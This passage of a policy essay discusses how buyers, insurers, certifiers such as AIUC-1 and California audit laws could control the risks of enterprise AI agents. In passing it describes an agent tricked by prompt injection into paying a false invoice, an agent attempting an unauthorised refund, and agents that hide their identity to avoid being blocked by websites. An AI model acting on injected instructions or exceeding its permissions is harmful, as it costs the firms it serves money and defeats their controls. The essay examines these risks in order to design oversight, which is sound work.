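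The membership has some advantages. Hospitals and retailers buy many of the same products, and civil society groups may speak up for patients or shoppers. But as a trade association, the National Retail Federation can circulate a model contract and can't make its members sign only on those terms. As a useful first step, five or six members could publish the same short list of tests and say which contracts will depend on them.

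### Where purchasing power runs out

A threat to leave is credible only if the buyer has another supplier. Enterprises can choose among dozens of agent platforms, but many of those platforms run on models from the same few developers. The bank can plausibly refuse a platform that can't give each agent its own login. Getting a leading model developer to accept unlimited liability will be much harder, because the obvious alternatives offer similar terms. Buyers will therefore probably have more success negotiating over platforms' features than over developers' contract terms.

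Buyers also want agents quickly. The manager who chooses a product may have promised savings this year, while the security team that wants another month of tests is accountable for losses that may never happen. If nine banks hold out for a network limit and a tenth signs without it, the tenth starts saving money first, and the other nine will find it harder to justify the delay to their boards.

Antitrust law restricts how buyers can hold each other to shared demands. In *Radiant Burners v. Peoples Gas* (1961), a gas heater maker alleged that an industry association had unfairly refused to approve its product and that gas utilities then wouldn't supply gas for use in it. The US Supreme Court let the claim proceed. Buyers who agreed to boycott any agent without their group's approval would invite a similar claim, especially if some of them sold competing agents.

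Buyers that set requirements together can reduce the antitrust risk by writing objective technical requirements, letting vendors comment, and applying the same test to every vendor. Each buyer should decide for itself whether to purchase a product that fails, and the group should not discuss prices. Courts generally accept such standards if they improve products and don't exclude rivals without good reason. But if each buyer decides alone, a vendor can try to persuade them one at a time to accept a product that fails.

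A firm with three IT staff cannot take part in these negotiations. It signs up online and accepts the vendor's terms, which Anthropic, for example, can change with 30 days' notice. The firm might use a trade association's model contract as a checklist for choosing among products, even if no vendor will sign it. Buying through a larger reseller that has negotiated better terms may also help, if the reseller passes them on.

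Companies don't buy every agent their employees use. Dickinson Wright notes that an employee may start one before the IT or legal department knows it exists. If someone on the finance team connects a personal AI assistant to the bank's mailbox, none of the bank's six clauses apply, because the employee accepted consumer terms. The bank has to prevent this in its own systems by refusing connections from products it hasn't approved. Offering an approved agent that staff want to use also helps.

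Buyers have the least reason to negotiate protections for outsiders, because they seldom pay for outsiders' losses. But some controls that buyers want for themselves, such as a list of permitted addresses, also protect outsiders.

For other controls, the buyer's interest conflicts with the outsider's. Meta is developing Poppy, a protocol that would signal to a company when a personal agent is acting for one of its customers. A similar signal from enterprise agents would let a site's owner refuse them, limit what they can do, or trace one that had caused damage. But Amazon, Delta and Yelp have already blocked some agents. An enterprise that needs information from such sites would get more work done with an agent that doesn't identify itself, so it has a reason not to require identification in the contract.

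## Insurance, certification and audit

When a bank insures itself against its AI agent's mistakes, the insurer also has a reason to care about the agent's controls. The insurer asks about them before it sells the policy, and it can charge more or refuse cover if one is missing. After a loss, it can check whether the bank had the controls it claimed.

Suppose an insurer asks a bank whether a person approves every payment to a new account. It quotes £120,000 a year without that control and £70,000 with it. If approvals cost £30,000 a year in staff time, adding them saves the bank £20,000 a year. If the discount were only £10,000, the bank would pay the higher premium and go without the approvals. Refusing to cover the bank without the control works better than a discount if the bank needs the insurance and can't find a less demanding insurer.

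An insurer that covers the bank can ask only for controls the bank can add, though it can also refuse to cover products that don't allow them. If the vendor holds the policy, the insurer can ask for a protective default in the product. The default would also help the firm with three IT staff, which may never discuss its agents with an insurer.

Insurers can also pay for prevention that no single customer would buy. The Institute for Law & AI gives the example of a fire-resistant house, which also protects the neighbouring houses. The owner ignores that benefit, but an insurer that covers most of the street takes it into account because it would pay for damage to those houses too. An insurer with two hundred customers on one agent platform would have the same reason to pay for a thorough test of that platform.

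### What an insurer has to know

To do any of this, an insurer needs a definition of an incident, records of past losses and a way to verify a customer's controls. The Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC), a startup that arranges insurance for agents, proposed a definition in July 2026 to the Financial Stability Board, which coordinates financial regulators internationally. AIUC's *Response to Consultation* defines an incident as an event in which AI causes or materially contributes to harm such as financial loss, or to an unauthorised action or a material control failure. A near miss could have become an incident but didn't, for example because a control worked. The false invoice is an incident if the bank pays it and a near miss if the gateway rejects the payment. The definition is broad enough for learning from failures, but an insurance policy would need a narrower one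 to settle which losses it covers.

ORX, through which banks pool their loss reports, is the obvious model for loss records. Its members use common definitions, according to the Observer, so a "system failure" at one bank can be compared with one at another. But they normally report only losses of at least €20,000, a threshold that would exclude the £8,400 payment. A database for agents should have a lower threshold and include near misses, because small failures and blocked attempts are likely to be the earliest evidence that a product is unsafe.

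It should also hide the enterprise's name but give the product's name and version, which vendors may well resist. An insurer also needs to know how much work the agents did, because fifty wrong payments are far more worrying out of ten thousand than out of ten million.

Verification is the hardest of the three. *The Insurance Industry's Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, points out that insurers can't see which models their customers run or whether those customers have the controls they claim.

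### The multi-factor authentication precedent

People who expect insurers to improve AI agents usually cite multi-factor authentication. The Observer's account is broadly accurate: cyber insurers made it a condition of cover, and companies adopted it to stay insured. Ransomware claims rose sharply around 2020, and insurers began to ask detailed questions and turn away applicants without multi-factor authentication.

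It is harder to say how much this helped. The largest American cyber insurers paid out about 66% of their premiums in claims in 2021 and about 45% in 2022. But they had also raised prices steeply, which lowers that percentage even if claims stay the same, and ransomware payments fell worldwide that year.

A 2023 analysis by the insurance broker Marsh McLennan provides more direct evidence because it compared customers' answers to security questionnaires with their later claims. Companies that used multi-factor authentication for all remote access, administrator accounts and sensitive data were about 1.4 times less likely to suffer a successful attack. Using it for only some of these did little to reduce the risk. The 1.4 figure may overstate the effect, since companies that are thorough about logins are probably careful in other ways.

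The effect on everyone else was modest. In the British government's annual survey, about 40% of businesses required two-factor authentication in 2025, only a few percentage points more than in 2022. Many small firms have no cyber insurance, so no insurer was asking them to adopt it. The Snowflake thefts also happened about three years after insurers began to insist on the control.

Some insurance applicants said they used multi-factor authentication when they didn't. International Control Services, an electronics manufacturer in Illinois, told the insurer Travelers in 2022 that it used multi-factor authentication for administrator access. After a ransomware attack that May, Travelers found that the company used it only for its firewall, and sued to cancel the policy. Within weeks, the company agreed to treat the policy as if it had never existed. In Canada, the city of Hamilton spent about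 C$18 million after a 2024 attack. Its insurer refused the claim because some departments had not yet adopted multi-factor authentication.

In both cases the insurer discovered the gap after the attack. Refusing to pay protected the insurer's money and perhaps frightened other customers into checking their answers, but it didn't help the victims. CSIS says cyber insurance took roughly 20 years to mature and never developed a way to verify controls. The second claim is slightly too strong, because some insurers scan their customers' internet-facing systems, but an outside scan can't show what an agent is allowed to do in a payment system.

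An insurer should therefore ask about specific actions, such as "Can an agent pay an account that isn't in the supplier's record?" The bank can demonstrate the answer in five minutes, and an investigator can check it later. If the insurer asks "Do your agents have least privilege?", the bank may say yes only because it hopes so.

### Who insures agents now

Many insurers would rather not cover these losses. Tech Policy Press' *Why Insurers May Unwittingly Become AI Safety Champions* relays a Financial Times report that AIG, Great American and WR Berkley sought regulators' permission to limit their liability for mistakes by agents and chatbots. AIG said it had no plans to use its exclusions at the time. Another insurer, Mosaic, called the technology too much of a "black box". Since January 2026, American insurers have been able to add standard wording that excludes generative AI from general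 liability policies.

AI Central's *The coverage gap* warns that protection may be reduced without separate notice, so an enterprise may miss the change. Older policies can also leave gaps that nobody intended. A crime policy might cover a payment that a fraudster tricks an employee into making, but might not cover the same fraud against an agent, because an agent isn't an employee. The enterprise may discover this only when it makes a claim.

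A few companies do sell cover. In February 2026 AIUC arranged a policy for ElevenLabs, which makes AI voice software, according to TBPN Digest's *AIUC launches the world's first AI insurance policy with ElevenLabs* (2026). The policy insures ElevenLabs, the vendor, against data leaks and financial losses from hallucinations (false statements by the AI), and traditional insurers back it. HSB, part of the reinsurer Munich Re, instead insures small and medium-sized businesses that use AI. Its policy covers bodily injury, property damage and advertising injury, so the business that loses £8,400 to a false invoice would probably get nothing.

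Armilla, which sells through the Lloyd's of London market, has advertised coverage limits of up to $25 million. When the cover launched in 2025, it applied if an AI tool performed worse than in an initial assessment. The bank could struggle to claim for a prompt injection under such a policy, because the model was always vulnerable to it.

The events that trigger payment therefore matter more than the size of the limit. A small excess, the part of each loss that the customer bears, matters too. If the bank's excess is £25,000, the insurer will not pay for the £8,400 loss, but it might pay if the agent repeats the mistake for a month.

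### The AIUC-1 standard

AIUC wants to solve the verification problem as well as sell insurance. It started in 2025 with $15 million from investors, including an Anthropic co-founder (Fortune, 2025). According to the audit firm Schellman, AIUC wrote AIUC-1, a private standard for agents, with the law firm Orrick, the Cloud Security Alliance and the research organisation MITRE. JPMorgan Chase and Microsoft also contributed.

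The standard has more than 50 controls in six areas: security, safety, reliability, accountability, data and privacy, and society. One control, in LatticeFlow AI's reproduction, requires safeguards that restrict an agent's access and actions to its context and objectives. Two of the four reliability controls deal with unsafe use of tools, and the compliance company Aguardic lists all four as mandatory. In AIUC's example of an agent that attempts an unauthorised refund, the vendor shows how the product authorises each use of a tool, limits the number or value of transactions, and logs each request. Human approval for sensitive actions is only a supplementary control, so a certified payment agent could lack the approval step that would have caught the false invoice.

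Certification normally takes four steps. AIUC helps the vendor fix gaps, then tests the agent with simulated attacks. An outside auditor, such as Schellman or the British standards body BSI (*AIUC Agentic AI Certification*), examines the vendor's evidence, and AIUC decides whether to issue the certificate. AIUC repeats its tests every quarter, and the auditor returns every year. Holders include ElevenLabs and the automation company UiPath.

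In *What to Make of AIUC-1, a New AI Agent Certification*, the security executive Lenny Zeltser identifies several weaknesses in the AIUC-1 standard. It does not define "AI agent", so the vendor chooses which product, tools and data the audit covers. The vendor also chooses the auditor. AIUC writes the standard, runs the tests, accredits the auditors, issues the certificates and sells the insurance that a certificate makes available. Zeltser compares this with the credit-rating agencies, which were paid by the companies they rated and gave inflated ratings before the 2008 crisis.

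AIUC's founders reply that AIUC itself would lose money from losses on certified agents. Its share of those losses depends on its contracts with the insurers that back the cover. If those insurers pay most of each claim, AIUC has less reason to be strict than the founders' reply suggests, and the insurers have more. It would therefore help a buyer to know whether the insurers repeat any of the tests.

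AIUC told the Financial Stability Board that a provider's certificate does not show that a bank has configured and controlled its own use properly, and that relying on a few assurance companies can itself create false confidence. It declared its commercial interest in the same document. AIUC says that changes such as a new model version, a new tool or a higher transaction limit should lead to reassessment, and the bank could make either of the last two in an afternoon.

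Nobody has yet shown that certified agents cause fewer incidents. Koyejo, the Stanford researcher, told Help Net Security that AIUC-1 is too new for a controlled comparison. He says early adopters of such standards report faster sales and clearer preparation for audits, which are good commercial reasons for a vendor to get certified but not evidence of safety. A bank can still use a certification report as evidence that somebody tested specific controls, if it checks that the tested version and tools match its own.

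### California's verifiers and auditors

California enacted two laws on 9 September 2026 that could make such evidence easier to judge. SB 813 lets the state designate expert assessors as independent verification organisations. AB 1405 creates a public register of AI auditors. The table is based on the enacted texts in CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026) and *AB 1405* (2026).

| | SB 813 | AB 1405 |
|---|---|---|
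| Deadline | State agency sets criteria by 1 January 2028 | Register opens by 1 January 2029 |
| Who must take part | Nobody has to hire a verifier | Only registered auditors may sell "covered" audits from 2029 |
| What it covers | Risk assessments of AI systems and models | Audits of controls needed to comply with state law |
| Payment | Assessed company may pay market rates, but not according to the result | Reasonable fees alone are not a conflict of interest |
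| What becomes public | The agency's criteria | The auditor's details and standards, with trade secrets removed |

Earlier versions of SB 813 would have given certified developers a defence in court or, in later drafts, a presumption that they had taken reasonable care. The legislature dropped both. An audit that follows one of the identified standards is now "relevant to, but not conclusive of" a lawsuit. Vendors therefore have less reason to volunteer, but a court can examine the setting that failed.

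From 2029 a bank could use a register to look up who audited a vendor and which standards the auditor uses. The audit report must state its scope, its results and any gaps in the evidence. But the auditor gives the report to the vendor, so the bank has to ask the vendor for it. The register covers only audits connected with state law, which leaves out most voluntary certificates, probably including AIUC-1. If the law did apply to AIUC's testing, AIUC might violate its ban on auditors evaluating controls they materially designed, because AIUC helps vendors fix gaps before it tests them.

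Citizen Portal reports that the California Chamber of Commerce opposed AB 1405 at a hearing, arguing that a register without clear standards would "breed distrust". The objection has some merit, since registered auditors have to follow recognised standards only where suitable ones exist. But the register would at least make bad auditors easier to identify and give people a way to report misconduct.

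### When the audited company pays

Both California laws leave vendors free to choose their own assessors. AI Frontiers' *Don’t Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees* objects to this arrangement. The FRONTIER Act, a bill in the US House, and a pilot scheme in Connecticut have the same arrangement. SB 813 forbids vendors from paying more for a favourable result, but a vendor can still switch to a more lenient assessor the next year.

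There is good evidence that the way auditors are chosen, paid and checked affects how honestly they report. Esther Duflo and three other economists ran a two-year experiment with factories in the Indian state of Gujarat, which have to pay for pollution audits. Some factories kept choosing their own auditors, while for the others the researchers assigned auditors at random, paid them from a central fund and had some of their readings checked. The assigned auditors were about 80% less likely to report falsely that a reading met the legal limit, and their factories reduced pollution. The experiment changed several things at once, so it can't show which mattered most. The security of an agent is also harder to measure than pollution, so a lenient auditor of agents is arguably harder to catch.

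An audit can be useful even when the audited company pays for it. Insurers helped found Underwriters Laboratories in 1894 to test electrical products, and manufacturers have long paid for its tests. The lab's mark stayed credible partly because fire insurers and inspectors relied on it and could see when products burned.

An auditor's independence also depends on access to models. METR's inquiry into the Hugging Face break-in used about $400,000 of model credits that OpenAI supplied free, according to The Next Web's *California is deciding who may verify AI* (2026). OpenAI was not paying for a favourable report, but it could have made the work much harder by refusing to supply the credits.

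AI Frontiers proposes compulsory liability insurance, so that the company judging the risk has its own money at stake. This improves on using an auditor who keeps the fee whatever happens. But insurers compete for customers too, and if serious losses are rare, a lax insurer can look successful for years. It would be cheaper to keep auditors but stop vendors from choosing them. Banks that use the same platform could jointly appoint an auditor and split the bill, or insurers could fund a pool that assigns auditors at random.

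### Losses that strike many firms at once

Ordinary insurance relies on customers not all having losses in the same year. Suppose an insurer covers 1,000 enterprises, and each has a 1% chance a year of losing $1 million because of its AI agent. If the losses are independent, the insurer expects to pay $10 million a year, and $20 million is enough to cover the claims in more than 99 years out of 100.

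Now suppose that all 1,000 use the same agent, and that each year there is a 1% chance of a flaw that affects them all. Expected losses are still $10 million a year, but a year with the flaw costs $1 billion. If investors want 8% a year to keep $1 billion available, that adds $80,000 to each customer's premium, on top of $10,000 for expected losses. If losses were independent, keeping the $20 million available would add only $1,600. Few enterprises would pay $90,000 to insure against a loss of $1 million, and an insurer that charged less could not pay the claims when the flaw appeared.

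Software has already caused losses of this kind. In July 2024 a faulty update from the security firm CrowdStrike disabled about 8.5 million Windows machines. By one estimate, the largest American companies lost $5.4 billion, of which insurance covered perhaps 10% to 20%.

The Price-Anderson Act of 1957 dealt with a similar problem for nuclear power. The operator of a large American reactor has to buy private insurance, now $500 million per site. If an accident costs more, every operator pays up to about $158 million for each of its reactors. This brings the total to around $16 billion, where the Act caps the industry's liability. Experts discussed a version for AI at the Congressional Internet Caucus panel in October. Keith reports that they saw pricing as difficult because the technology changes fast and different companies' systems may share weaknesses.

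Trout (2024) designed a compulsory scheme for AI disasters. Developers would pay a fee for each training run above a certain amount of computing power, and independent experts would help model the risk. Developers alone would be liable, whether or not they had been careless, because Trout considers them best placed to prevent a disaster at low cost. Making only developers liable avoids disputes over who pays, but gives enterprises less reason to limit the agents they deploy.

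The nuclear comparison has limits. An accident at one reactor rarely makes others fail, whereas the same weakness may exist in several companies' models. There are far fewer leading developers than reactors. If the six companies that signed the White House accord each contributed $158 million, the fund would hold less than $1 billion, so they would have to contribute much more or the state would have to cover the rest. Reactors also operate under licences with government inspectors on site, so insurers never had to enforce safety alone.

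Trout recommends basing the fee on computing power, which is easy to measure but is a poor measure of containment. A developer that trained a large model behind an excellent boundary could pay as much as one that left the boundary open. The fee would also not apply to an agent platform that trains no models but runs a faulty gateway for a thousand enterprises. A failure of that gateway might be too widespread for an ordinary insurer and too small for a disaster scheme. AIUC's exposure measures offer a better basis for charging such a platform: the value and speed of the transactions its agents can make, how many institutions share it, and how long it takes to detect and reverse an error. The platform could then lower its fee by adding a transaction cap or a faster way to stop its agents.
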